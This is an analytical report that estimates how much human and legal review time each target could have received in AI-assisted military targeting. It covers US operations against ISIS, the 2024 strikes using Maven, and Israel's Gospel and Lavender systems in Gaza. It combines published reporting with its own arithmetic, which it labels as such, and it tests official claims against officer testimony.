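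Staff could request approval for a scheduled strike days before the attack. On the evening of 31 May 2015, a fires officer on the task force's staff emailed to ask for a deputy commander's approval of a target for attack on 2 June. CENTCOM later released the email with the target's name removed, but the target was apparently in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The Combined Joint Task Force – Operation Inherent Resolve's *Appointment of Investigating Officer* (2015) puts the Hawija attack at 21:20 Greenwich time on 2 June, about two days after the request (own arithmetic). Those two days are elapsed time for the last stage only, and the deputy commander could have spent an hour or five minutes of them on the file. Despite the longer approval period, the task force appointed an officer on 21 July to establish who had authorised the attack and whether it met the legal tests of military necessity and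 proportionality.

RAND's separate study of the 2017 battle for Raqqa suggests that urgent decisions also dominated there. Austin, by then Defense Secretary, had asked for the study, which drew on strike logs, after-action reports and interviews with more than 80 people. *Civilian Casualties*, a repost of RAND's summary by the Syrian activist group Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently, reports RAND's finding that the vast majority of air strikes were dynamic and left little time to reduce the risk to civilians. *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022) reports an estimate by Amnesty International and Airwars of 1,600 civilian deaths in the city. This evidence alone does not show that hurried review caused the deaths, because ISIS was fighting from inside a populated city and even a well-reviewed strike could kill people nobody had seen.

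### The night of 2 February 2024

On 2 February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and US officials said Maven had helped find targets. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting on the software, people review Maven's output and authorise any response. In tests cited in the same summary, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. Those tests do not show how many of Maven's suggestions reviewers rejected before the February strikes, or how many of the targets struck Maven had found.

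Eighty-five is about five times the 16 targets a day of the first six months against ISIS, but each target did not necessarily receive a fifth of the attention, because some may have come from a target bank. If 50 reviewers worked 12 hours a day and did nothing else, 85 targets would have received 7 person-hours each if the whole review took one day, and 35 if it took five. If the reviewers had also rejected four of every ten targets proposed to them, they would have reviewed about 142, and the five-day figure would fall to 21 person-hours. These figures are this report's own arithmetic, and every input except the 85 is assumed.

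## Gaza: targets per day and the staff of the targeting directorate

Aviv Kochavi, Israel's former military chief of staff, gave both a daily number of targets for Gaza and a rough staff size in a June 2023 Ynetnews interview, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. He said the military's Targeting Directorate had "hundreds of officers and soldiers" and used artificial intelligence. During the 11-day war in Gaza in May 2021, he said, the directorate generated 100 new targets a day, and forces attacked half of them. He said the military had previously produced 50 targets a year in Gaza.

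Israel announced the directorate in 2019, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute. The directorate's job was to build up a stock of targets before fighting began, so that the air force would not run out again. A Washington Post investigation, published 14 months after the war began in October 2023, describes two of the systems analysts used. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) supplies the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets, while Lavender scores individuals by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

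At Kochavi's rates, the directorate would have produced 1,100 targets during the 11-day war, and forces would have attacked 550 of them (own arithmetic). *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reports that Israel struck 1,500 targets in that war, about 200 of them from the Gospel. The Washington Post cites a talk in which a commander said 450 targets were hit with the help of data science. These figures may be compatible, since 450 is nine days of attacks at 50 a day and the Gospel was only one of several programs. Even 550 would be 37 per cent of the 1,500 (own arithmetic), so most of the targets struck probably came from the existing bank or from other units.

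### Targets struck from October 2023

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2023) had struck over 11,000 targets in Gaza by 1 November 2023. Airwars divides this total by 23 days and gets about 478 a day, but does not explain why it uses 23. The IDF's *Daily Recap* (2023) labels 1 November as day 26 of the war, counting from 7 October, which gives 423 a day (own arithmetic). CNN used 25 days and got more than 440, as IANS reported. The best-supported divisor is 26, but using 23 instead raises the result by only 13 per cent, far less than the uncertainty about staff numbers.

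Later totals show that the pace fell. Israel National News reported more than 15,000 targets around 10 November, and Brumfiel reported more than 22,000 by mid-December. The last two totals in the table come from the IDF's *32,000 Air Targets Struck* (2024) and *Operational Targets* (2024) and cover only targets struck from the air. The daily averages are this report's own calculations.

| Date | Announced total | Per day since 7 October | Per day since the previous total |
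|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 11,000 | 423 | – |
| About 10 November 2023 | 15,000 | 429 | 444 |
| 14 December 2023 | 22,000 | 319 | 206 |
| 2 April 2024 | 32,000 (air only) | 179 | About 91 (mixed counts) |
| 25 September 2024 | 40,300 (air only) | 114 | 47 |

A temporary truce that ended on 1 December lowered the average for that period. In the two weeks after the truce, the air force hit more than 3,500 sites, or about 250 a day (own arithmetic). The Israeli historian Adam Raz told The Washington Post that the military was hitting roughly two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. Over a full day that would be 2,880 targets, nearly seven times the average for the first 26 days (own arithmetic), so the rate probably applied only in short bursts.

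The directorate produced far fewer new targets than forces struck. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, from early November 2023, reports an average of some 150 a day. The Times of Israel's *IDF says it's using AI* reports about 1,200 new targets since the ground offensive began the week before, or about 170 a day if that means seven days (own arithmetic). These rates are little more than a third of the 423 a day that forces were striking. The other targets struck could have come from the pre-war bank or from other units, and some strikes could have been repeat attacks on the same target.

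The IDF's April 2024 data give a much lower output. They list just over 3,600 targets marked as potential threats through the directorate's centre during the war, in addition to those marked earlier. That is about 20 a day over 179 days, and fewer than the 4,050 the centre would have produced by 2 November at 150 a day (own arithmetic). The IDF may have counted only some of the centre's output as potential threats.

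Ynetnews also reports that the directorate entered the war with several thousand targets in Gaza and had since tripled its list. Adding 4,050 targets would triple a list of only about 2,000, bringing it to about 6,000, half of the 12,000 that forces had struck by then (own arithmetic). The article's headline describes all 12,000 as "identified", but its text describes them as struck. DefenseMirror's *Over 12,000 Targets in Gaza Attacked* also puts the number attacked at 12,000, and credits intelligence, the air force, the navy and the army's Southern Command jointly.

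### Dividing the directorate's hours

Kochavi's "hundreds" could mean from about 200 to 900. In April 2023, The Jerusalem Post's *A new kind of 'bank'* reported 200 trained targeting soldiers at one site. The Washington Post reported about 300 soldiers working around the clock early in the war. The table below uses staff sizes of 200, 300 and 900, and assumes that everyone works 10 hours a day and spends half of that time on review. A staff of 300 would then supply 1,500 person-hours of review a day. The results are this report's own calculations.

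| Staff (assumed) | May 2021: 100 new targets a day | October 2023: 423 struck a day | October 2023 if forces struck half of those nominated (846 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 person-hours | 2.4 person-hours | 1.2 person-hours |
| 300 | 15 person-hours | 3.5 person-hours | 1.8 person-hours |
| 900 | 45 person-hours | 10.6 person-hours | 5.3 person-hours |

With Airwars' 478 a day, the results for 300 staff would be 3.1 and 1.6 person-hours. The last column is a guess, because it applies Kochavi's figure, that half the targets were attacked, to a different war. Neither the share of targets that reviewers approved (p) nor the share of those that forces attacked (q) is public. For 2021, p may be impossible to recover, because a review of that war cited by Brumfiel found that the military had not kept data on the targets its analysts discarded.

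The columns for 2021 and 2023 also count different things. The 100 a day were new targets from the directorate, while the 423 were targets struck, whatever their origin. The 1,500 targets struck over 11 days in 2021 average 136 a day, or 11 person-hours per target with 300 staff. Comparing targets struck in both wars, labour per target fell by about two-thirds if staff numbers stayed the same. Comparing new targets, 100 a day in 2021 and 150 in 2023, it fell from 15 person-hours to 10 (own arithmetic).

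None of these averages supports the claim that each target got only seconds of attention. If 423 targets a day received one minute each, the total would be about seven person-hours, less than one analyst's shift (own arithmetic). Even at one target every 30 seconds, 300 people would have averaged 31 person-minutes per target on these assumptions (own arithmetic). Evidence of very short reviews, such as one officer's testimony that he gave each target 20 seconds, has to come from people who did the work or from records of it.

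An average of several hours doesn't disprove such testimony either, since the directorate could have spent those hours on something else. The Washington Post reports that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. If each of the 423 daily targets took three minutes, vetting would have used 21 person-hours a day, or 1.4 per cent of the 1,500 available. If each took five hours, vetting would have needed 2,115 person-hours, more than the staff had. If 70 per cent took five hours and the rest three minutes, vetting would have used almost all the available time (own arithmetic).

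*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, treats the number of analysts as the central issue. It argues that the Gospel and Lavender could be a useful starting point if enough analysts examined every location from the Gospel and each of the 37,000 people Lavender recommended. Spending an hour on each person would take 37,000 person-hours, or about 25 days of the assumed directorate's entire review time (own arithmetic). Hour-long checks were therefore possible in principle, but they would have left no time to review buildings during those days.

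### Staff who do not review and reviewers elsewhere

Many people in a targeting unit write software, maintain databases or collect intelligence rather than review targets. The Jerusalem Post describes a separate intelligence headquarters for Gaza where each person at a computer collects or analyses one kind of material, such as satellite images or intercepted signals. The Washington Post reported that by October 2023, 60 per cent of the staff of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit that developed the Gospel, had engineering or technical jobs.

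If the directorate had the same mix (assumed), 120 of its 300 people would remain for everything else. If they spent half their time on review, they would have 85 person-minutes per target at the October 2023 rate. If they spent a tenth, they would have 17. If three people each reviewed every target, each would then have under six minutes per target (own arithmetic; the tenth and the three reviewers are also assumed). The estimate can therefore fall from hours to minutes with the same number of staff.

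Other corrections raise the estimate. "Around the clock" could mean that 300 posts were filled at all hours, which would take more than 300 people. In that case, if half the time still went on review, each target would have had 8.5 person-hours (own arithmetic). Reservists could also have enlarged the staff. An officer in the air force's own project for planning high-value targets recalled people arriving from home to take up positions, according to Ynetnews' *The hardest moments were when hostages were killed by our strikes*. That project now has more than 100 people, and adding 100 to the assumed 300 raises the estimate from 3.5 to 4.7 person-hours (own arithmetic).

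Some reviewers worked in field commands. IDF's *Meet the Officers Responsible for the Counterterrorism Efforts* explains that intelligence officers in Southern Command decoded target data and passed it to the air force. Troops on the ground also found targets. Before the 1 November announcement, soldiers saw fighters barricaded in a multi-storey building and directed aircraft to strike it. The announced total may include such attacks, even if the directorate never handled them. If the directorate reviewed only its own 150 new targets a day, 300 people would have had 10 person-hours for each (own arithmetic).

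Urgent attacks could still get very little time. In one case reported by Ynetnews, an army sensor detected an anti-tank squad preparing to fire, staff at the target bank brought in more intelligence, and a jet hit the squad, all within six minutes.

Earlier work on the file would add to these hours for targets from the pre-war bank. The Washington Post describes the usual requirements: at least two independent sources, continual updates, and approval by a senior officer and a military lawyer before a target entered the bank. The Jerusalem Post reports that staff also recheck a target shortly before an attack to confirm that the military object is still there and no new civilians have moved in.

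### From 50 a year to 100 a day

The evidence suggests that both the number of staff and the definition of a target changed between the two periods Kochavi compares, so his figures alone don't show how review time changed. An increase from 50 targets a year to 100 a day is 730-fold (own arithmetic). If both had stayed constant, staff doing the same work would have had 1/730 of the time for each target.

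Other accounts give much smaller increases. JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did’* (2022) reports that Kochavi said in November 2022 that a year's worth of targets now took a month or two, depending on the arena. The Jerusalem Post reports a rise from 10 targets in 10 days to around 100. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who worked for the Israeli government on targeting, told Brumfiel that 20 officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. He thought the Gospel and related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days. The figures in the last column are this report's own calculations.

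| Account | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, 2023 | 50 a year in Gaza | 100 a day during a war | 730-fold |
| Kochavi, 2022 | One year's output | The same output in one or two months | 6- to 12-fold |
| The Jerusalem Post | 10 in 10 days | About 100 in 10 days | 10-fold |
| Mimran | 50 to 100 in 300 days | About 200 in 10 to 12 days | 50- to 120-fold |

Kochavi's 2023 comparison is between a peacetime year and the daily rate in an 11-day war. Even if the directorate had produced no Gaza targets in 2021 beyond the war's 1,100, its output for the year would have been 22 times the previous 50 a year (own arithmetic). The Jerusalem Post's earlier rate works out at 365 targets a year, about seven times Kochavi's 50, perhaps because the unit also prepared targets in Lebanon and elsewhere. Mimran's later figure counts software suggestions, which analysts could still reject.

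The staff almost certainly grew. In Kochavi's interview, the "machine" that made 100 targets a day is the directorate, including its hundreds of people. The Washington Post introduces the same comparison with the words "Before the Gospel", which makes the software look responsible for the entire increase. On the same assumed hours and review share, Mimran's 20 officers would have had 300 to 600 person-hours per target, and a directorate of 300 producing 100 targets a day would have had 15 person-hours per target. That is a 20- to 40-fold fall (own arithmetic), which is still large but far smaller than 730-fold. Staffing has since changed again. Ynetnews' *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran*, from March 2026, reports that manpower has increased in recent years.

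Colonel Uri, head of the military's digital transformation unit, however, said in 2023 that work which took hours now took minutes, "with a few more minutes for human review". Inquirer Technology's *Israel AI facilitates military operations* also quotes him as saying that the military did much more "with the same amount of people". Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023) describes one system that recommends targets and another, Fire Factory, that assigns approved targets to aircraft and proposes a schedule. People review the output of both. Colonel Uri did not run the targeting directorate, and the few minutes he mentioned may have been for checking a schedule rather than for checking whether a building is a military target.

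According to The Jerusalem Post, the military once had the resources to search thoroughly only for senior figures, but after 2019 it could also look for low-ranking fighters from vague clues. One man's only known location was near a small "green and orange wall". A commander and a low-ranking fighter each count as one target, although the commander's file may have taken far more work.

Much of the time saved had previously been taken up by gathering and connecting data. The Jerusalem Post reports that incriminating a new target took three minutes instead of 24 hours, and a former officer told The Washington Post that image recognition cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Software could reduce total labour like this without shortening the final human check. RUSI doubts that the Gospel produces finished targets, and thinks it more likely that software finds patterns and people create the targets.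 Commanders would probably want several people to cross-check each result, which would use up some of the time saved.

There is more direct evidence that the military reduced its checks after October 2023. Two people familiar with the practice told The Washington Post that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but lowered the requirement to one at the start of the war. An intelligence officer said that some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction.

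## Gaza: how much time military lawyers could give each target

Israeli officials and several outside writers say that a military lawyer reviews every target before an attack. According to RUSI, lawyers must sign off on every target, "even if there are hundreds in a single day". Officials have given approximate numbers of lawyers, which we can use to estimate how much time lawyers could give each target in October 2023.

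### The claim and its exceptions

*The tyranny of context* (Schmitt and Merriam, 2015) is the most detailed public description of the Israeli system, and John Merriam's later piece for Articles of War is based on it. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, and Merriam visited Israel in December 2014, and one of them returned in February 2015. They interviewed senior commanders and lawyers, read targeting guidance and inspected an operations centre, but did not assess any particular attack. They conceded that their approach might look biased. Jadaliyya, an online magazine on the Middle East, objects that they relied on access granted by the military they were studying.

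Military lawyers go through a checklist for each pre-planned target and mark it approved, conditional or not approved. For example, they might approve an attack on a bridge only at night, when civilians are not using it. Commanders may not attack a target that the lawyers have rejected. If significant new intelligence comes in before the strike, everyone involved, including the legal adviser, must reassess the target.

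In 2015 the Israeli military released a target file from the previous year's war in Gaza, and Ynetnews described it. The target was a house in Khan Younis belonging to a commander of the armed group Islamic Jihad. The file gave the house's coordinates, listed the people and weapons inside, and recorded that there were no sensitive sites within 100 metres. Military lawyers approved the attack on condition that forces carried it out at night, watched the house in real time, and first fired a small warning projectile onto the roof.

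Schmitt and Merriam write, however, that lawyers generally take no part in individual decisions by ground forces. Ground divisions run "attack cells", small teams that find urgent targets and direct fire at them. Lawyers help write the rules for these cells and advise the division's commander, but not the cell commanders. The lawyers' absence surprised the two researchers, because urgent cases are often the least clear. This could also affect a large share of attacks. Former legal officers told them of conflicts in which most pre-planned targets ran out within days, after which nearly all attacks were on newly emerged targets.

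David Bernstein, an American law professor, makes a broader version of the claim in *How Israeli Lawyers Vet Bombing Targets*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy in December 2025. After a briefing by an Israeli military lawyer, he wrote that the lawyers "literally vet every target". He mentions one exception, for ground forces under direct attack that need immediate air support. Even then, local commanders must seek approval from better-trained superiors if time allows. Bernstein admits that a commander could falsely claim urgency to avoid the process, and would probably not be caught unless he did so often.

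In Bernstein's account, a lawyer must vet the target when an attack cell finds a rocket crew and no Israeli troops are under fire, but in Schmitt and Merriam's, a lawyer would normally have no part in that decision. Practice may have changed in the decade between the two accounts, or the briefing may have simplified it. Merriam wrote in Articles of War in 2023 that legal advice was available at every level of command, which is compatible with either account.

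The exception for troops under fire probably doesn't cover the most disputed attacks. Garlasco (2024), who once led targeting intelligence teams at the Pentagon, argues in *Legal Questions Answered and Unanswered in Israel’s Air War in Gaza* that most of the questionable strikes were not close air support. He thinks they were either planned well ahead or aimed at Hamas leaders whom the military had just located.

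Official statements during the war were less absolute than Bernstein's. An Israeli legal adviser told Newsweek in January 2024 that for pre-planned drone strikes, a lawyer deliberated with weapons experts and the operational leader. The adviser said the process was much quicker for the many real-time targets, and that units had to follow the legal protocols. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) report in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* that the military said analysts and high-ranking officers examine targets identified with AI. Their paraphrase doesn't mention lawyers, but this is only weak evidence that none took part.

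### How many lawyers there were

Israel's military lawyers belong to the Military Advocate General's Corps. In wartime, officers and reservists reinforce its international law department, and together they form the Operational Law Apparatus. The IDF's web page *International Law Division* (2021) describes this arrangement but gives no staff numbers. The available numbers come from researchers and journalists. The 2014 figure, for example, is from *Attorneys at War*, a sympathetic profile of the department republished by JINSA, a pro-Israel institute in Washington.

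| Date | Group | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | International law department | "20 or so" | JINSA |
| 2015 | Whole corps | About 1,000, of whom roughly 300 on active duty | Schmitt and Merriam |
| 2015 | Operational Law Apparatus | "Several dozen" | Schmitt and Merriam |
| December 2023 | Operational legal advisers | About 36 full-time and over 100 reservists | The Jerusalem Post |
| January 2024 | Legal personnel active in the war | More than 100 | Newsweek |

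The last two figures come from unnamed Israeli officials. They are compatible, since "more than 100" could mean the reservists alone or the whole group of about 136.

The accounts differ slightly on where the lawyers worked. Newsweek's source said each brigade had its own legal expert, who gave much of the advice to the brigade commander by phone. The Jerusalem Post's source said advisers worked at headquarters, regional commands and divisions, which are larger than brigades. A lawyer at a division could also have advised its brigades by phone.

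Both wartime figures date from at least two months after the heaviest bombing. The Jerusalem Post later reported that the department's lawyers were at their posts by 11:30 a.m. on 7 October, so the regular staff was available from the start. The reservists may have taken longer to arrive.

### Seventy-five minutes or fifteen

The estimate uses Airwars' rate of 478 targets a day for October 2023 and a staff of 100.

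| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Targets per day | 478 | Reported (Airwars' average) |
| Legal personnel | 100 | Reported as "more than 100" |
| Hours worked per day | 12 | Assumed |
| Share of time spent on targets | One half | Assumed |
| Lawyers reviewing targets, low case | 20 | Assumed |

One hundred lawyers would have supplied 600 person-hours of target review a day, or about 75 lawyer-minutes for each of 478 targets. If only 20 of them reviewed targets, each target would have had about 15 minutes. At the lower rate of 423 targets a day, these rise to 85 and 17 minutes, and with 136 lawyers and 478 targets the average is 102 minutes (own arithmetic).

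In the 2014 war, according to JINSA, the military prepared and used more than 4,000 "target cards" for planned strikes in 50 days, or about 80 a day, and each needed a lawyer's approval. Assuming the same working hours, the department's 20 lawyers would have had 90 minutes per card (own arithmetic). By October 2023, targets per day had risen about sixfold and the number of lawyers about fivefold, so the average legal time per target may have changed little. But this comparison makes 2023 look better than it should, because the 20 lawyers in 2014 also had help from the Operational Law Apparatus. Assuming 40 people shared the work, each card would have had three hours.

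### Other duties and other fronts

No evidence supports the assumption that lawyers spent half their time on targets, and they had many other duties. The Jerusalem Post reports that the department advised on evacuations of more than a million people at a time, rules of engagement for as many as 50,000 infantry and tank crew, fighting in tunnels, mass detention and humanitarian aid. One team dealt only with the risk that foreign authorities would arrest Israeli soldiers abroad. If these duties left 100 lawyers with a tenth of their time for targets, the average would fall to 15 minutes per target, the same as with 20 lawyers spending half their time on them (own arithmetic).

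Investigations probably took up less of these lawyers' time. Schmitt and Merriam explain that the corps separates the lawyers who investigate possible crimes from those who advise on operations, and that the two groups' only shared superior is the Military Advocate General. But the international law department advises on war-crimes inquiries abroad, and its officers may have had to gather facts about past strikes. If Newsweek's source counted the investigators among the "legal personnel", the staff figure is too high for estimating review time per target.

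Some of the 100 lawyers were not working on Gaza. Newsweek reports that lawyers also served with Northern Command, which was then fighting Hezbollah. The published accounts don't say how staff were divided between fronts. Assuming a third worked elsewhere, the 75 minutes would fall to 50 (own arithmetic). The lawyers assigned to brigades and divisions also advised ground commanders, and may have seen few of the air force's targets.

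### Targets that needed more than one review, or none

If lawyers reviewed two targets for every one struck, an assumed ratio, the averages would halve to about 38 and 7.5 minutes. A second legal check just before the strike would have to fit within that time.

Other corrections reduce the number of reviews. Lieutenant Colonel Eran Shamir-Borer, a senior lawyer in the department, told reporters in 2015 that planners had prepared thousands of targets before and during the 2014 war and put all of them in the target bank. If lawyers had already reviewed 3,000 of the 11,000 targets before October 2023 (assumed) and did not review them again, the low figure would rise from 15 to 21 minutes (own arithmetic). The increase would be smaller if they had to reconsider old approvals.

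Lawyers also have more time per target if some attacks get no individual legal review. If half of the 478 were urgent targets that ground forces attacked under general rules (assumed), 20 lawyers would have had 30 minutes for each of the others (own arithmetic). The average time per reviewed target would be longer, but the claim that lawyers vet every target would be false.

Rules set in advance could have replaced part of the legal work on planned targets too. The New York Times reported, according to a Reuters summary carried by Dawn, that immediately after 7 October the military let mid-ranking officers attack a wide range of targets where up to 20 civilians risked being killed. Under such a rule, a mid-ranking officer could approve a strike expected to kill 15 civilians without referring it to a more senior officer. A lawyer might still have reviewed the strike, but might have treated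 the limit as settling much of the legal question. Shamir-Borer held in 2015 that proportionality, the weighing of expected civilian harm against military advantage, must be judged separately for each attack.

Senior government lawyers worked at an even more general level. Zimuki's *'International defenders'* describes discussions early in the war in which these lawyers examined the "target bank" and whether the harm needed to eliminate Hamas's leaders and infrastructure would be proportionate. After such a discussion, an official could fairly say that lawyers had examined the bank, even if no lawyer had read a particular file in it.

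Outsiders often can't tell which kind of approval a target had. After Israel killed a radio journalist at his home in Gaza in 2021, Yesh Din, an Israeli human rights group cited by CPJ, said the Military Advocate General's office might have approved the policy that made him a target or cleared the strike itself. It objected that the same office later decides whether such a strike deserves a criminal investigation.

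Lawyers might also have reviewed similar targets together, though the accounts of the review process don't mention this. A senior legal official told The Jerusalem Post that single tunnel shafts and anti-tank positions, which the military might have ignored in earlier campaigns, could now be worth attacking. If a lawyer spent 150 minutes reviewing ten shafts in one evacuated district as a group, the average would still be 15 minutes per shaft, but most of that time might go to the legal question common to all ten and very little to whether a family was still living above a particular shaft.

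### What would have made the claim implausible

The estimate can show whether lawyers had enough time to review every target individually, but not whether they did. The answer depends on how long the shortest real review takes, which none of the officials has said. Suppose it takes five minutes to read a prepared file, go through the checklist and record a decision. Reviewing 478 targets a day would then take about 40 lawyer-hours, which seven lawyers could cover if they worked 12-hour days and spent half their time on targets (own arithmetic).

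By that standard, the official claim would be implausible if there had been six or fewer lawyers, or if they had averaged less than five minutes per target. The reported staff is far larger than six, and even the low case of 20 lawyers allows three times the minimum time. The claim becomes implausible only if several unfavourable assumptions are all true. For example, 20 lawyers who spent a tenth of their day on targets would have had three minutes for each (own arithmetic).

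At five minutes per target, 20 lawyers spending half their time on review could cover 1,440 targets a day, and 100 could cover 7,200. Adam Raz's figure of two targets a minute would come to 2,880 a day if forces kept up that rate for a full day. The group of 20 could not have given each of those targets five minutes that day (own arithmetic).

If a proper review of a house with people in it takes an hour, 478 such targets would need 80 lawyers spending half their time on reviews (own arithmetic). That is most of the staff Newsweek reported, who covered both fronts and had other duties. A lawyer could plausibly have looked at every planned target, but it is much less plausible that a lawyer studied each one for an hour.

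The target cards would be better evidence than these averages. Each card should carry a lawyer's tick, so the military could count how many of the 11,000 targets had a tick, how many a lawyer rejected or made conditional, and how many went ahead without a card because they were urgent.

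## Gaza: checking the arithmetic against the 20-second account

In April 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer said he had spent 20 seconds on each person he approved for attack. Most of the averages estimated above for analysts and lawyers range from several minutes to several hours per target. Calculating the total labour implied by 20 seconds per person helps to test whether a staff shortage could have made the checks so short.

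### The testimony and the denial

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find people to attack. They said the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Anyone who scored above a threshold, which commanders could change, became a potential target. Four of the six said the list of potential targets had reached about 37,000 people, most of them thought to be junior members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

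The 20-second figure comes from only one of Abraham's sources, a senior officer he calls B. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," B. said, adding that he did dozens a day. He was checking that the person was a man, for instance by listening to a recorded voice. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

McKernan and Davies (2024), in *'The machine did it coldly'*, reported the same testimony in the Guardian on the same day. Their article does not independently confirm Abraham's account, because the testimony came from the six officers who had spoken to him. It also seems to quote two officers where Abraham quotes only B. Fortune (2024) attributed the checks of a few seconds more broadly, to "the intelligence officers", but noted that it could not verify the unnamed sources' claims.

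The IDF rejected the account in a written reply, which the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It called some of the claims "baseless in fact" and denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom forces could attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions, and staff to assess the expected civilian harm case by case.

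The military's reply described what its rules require without addressing B.'s account of what he did. It did not mention the 20 seconds, and Opinio Juris notes that the military never explicitly denied them. The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept, because Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of a military data science centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The same officer stressed that people make the final decisions. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims without access to the military's systems.

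### From seconds to person-hours

Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes 740,000 seconds, or about 206 person-hours. Assuming "dozens" means 50 a day, B. spent under 17 minutes a day on these checks. Assuming 20 officers worked at that pace, they would have checked 1,000 people a day and finished the list in 37 days (own arithmetic).

The next table shows how long the same 20 officers would have needed to review the targets if they had spent ten hours a day on nothing else. The number of officers, their hours and every review time except 20 seconds are assumptions, and the results are this report's own calculations.

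| Time per person | Total labour for 37,000 people | Days for 20 officers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 person-hours | 1 |
| 1 minute | 617 person-hours | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 6,170 person-hours | 31 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 person-hours | 185 |
| One ten-hour working day | 370,000 person-hours | 1,850 |

Ten-minute reviews would have taken 31 days, compared with 37 days for 20-second checks at 50 a day. The shorter checks would have taken more days because 50 of them leave more than nine and a half hours of a ten-hour day unused. An officer who used the whole day could have spent 12 minutes on each of the 50 people (own arithmetic).

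On these figures, a shortage of staff does not necessarily explain the 20-second reviews. According to Abraham, officers received permission to adopt Lavender's lists without further checks about two weeks into the war, and a truce stopped the bombing on 24 November. In the about 34 days between, 20 officers could have spent 11 minutes reviewing each of the 37,000 people (own arithmetic).

### The officers' own reasons

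The officers Abraham interviewed mostly explained the short checks by policy and by trust in the software. Permission to rely on Lavender came after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it had identified about 90 per cent of them correctly. B. said officers checked more fully at first but stopped once they came to rely on the system. Another officer thought only senior commanders were worth the time, and said that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

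That describes a choice about how to use staff, which hiring more officers would not necessarily have changed. Fortune attributes the short checks to the length of the list and the low importance of most people on it. The arithmetic better supports the second reason.

But the officer who did not want to invest manpower also said that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". Incrimination was the older procedure for approving an attack on a person. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the person was a senior militant, find his address and contact details, and establish when he was at home. If this took one working day per person, 20 officers would have needed about five years for the list. Even 300 people, each working five hours a day, would have needed eight months. Both estimates are this report's own arithmetic and use assumed inputs.

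A shortage of staff is therefore a good explanation for abandoning the old procedure for junior militants, but not for why its replacement took 20 seconds instead of ten minutes. The commander of Unit 8200, which developed Lavender and the Gospel, made a similar argument in a 2021 book. He called people a "bottleneck" and wrote that no number of staff could produce enough targets per day in wartime.

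B. also described days when officers ran short of targets. His superiors kept demanding more, and when too few people were above the threshold, officers attacked people who met a lower one. "We finished our targets very quickly," he said. But an officer called C. recalled that another 36,000 targets were always waiting. C. may have meant everyone on the list, while B. may have meant only the people forces were ready to attack. If B. is right, his team had spare time on at least some days.

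### A changing list, other duties and urgent batches

The list peaked at 37,000 people, but B. said that the numbers "changed all the time" with the threshold, so the total number of checks could have been higher or lower. If 74,000 different people had appeared on the list over time, ten minutes each would have kept the 20 officers busy for 62 days instead of 31 (own arithmetic). But the military had announced only 32,000 air targets of every kind by April 2024, so many people on the list may never have come up for approval. Some may also have had no individual check. B. said of the houses bombed at dawn that "we didn't go through them one by one", because officers had put all the names into automated systems.

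The officers also had other work, and no public roster shows how much. If each officer had only one hour a day for these checks (assumed), he could not have spent ten minutes on each of 50 people, but he could have spent 72 seconds, more than three times the 20 seconds B. reported (own arithmetic). Twenty seconds would have been the most he could spend on each person only if his other duties had left him about 17 minutes a day for the checks.

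Urgent batches are a more serious objection, since a monthly average can hide hours when officers had no time to review targets. One officer told Abraham that he added about 1,200 people in a single day to a system that tracked when they entered their homes. Checking each of them for 20 seconds would take one person 6 hours and 40 minutes. At ten minutes each, it would take 200 person-hours, or a ten-hour day for 20 officers (own arithmetic). A team of five could not have done it that day. However, the officer said he acted on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He could have added the names over several days, unless his superiors wanted the pace restored at once.

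Tracking alerts could also have come in bunches. If 300 men came home in the same hour and five officers were on duty, each officer would have had one minute per man (own arithmetic, inputs assumed). But officers could have checked a man's identity before he came home, because it did not depend on where he was. Some attacks also came hours after the alert. In the full report, reprinted as Transcend Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an officer recalls a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house seven hours later, at 3 a.m., without a successful second check. By then he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families were in the building.

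The war-crimes researcher Christopher Elliott argues in Opinio Juris that there were too few staff, but he is writing about lawyers. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty for targeting at a time. He finds it implausible that they could have reviewed targets diligently at that pace. But his figures work out to nearly 17 lawyer-minutes per target (own arithmetic), more than three times the five minutes assumed above for a short review. Those 100 hours also came before the permission to adopt Lavender's lists, so they are weak evidence about conditions when B. was making his 20-second checks.

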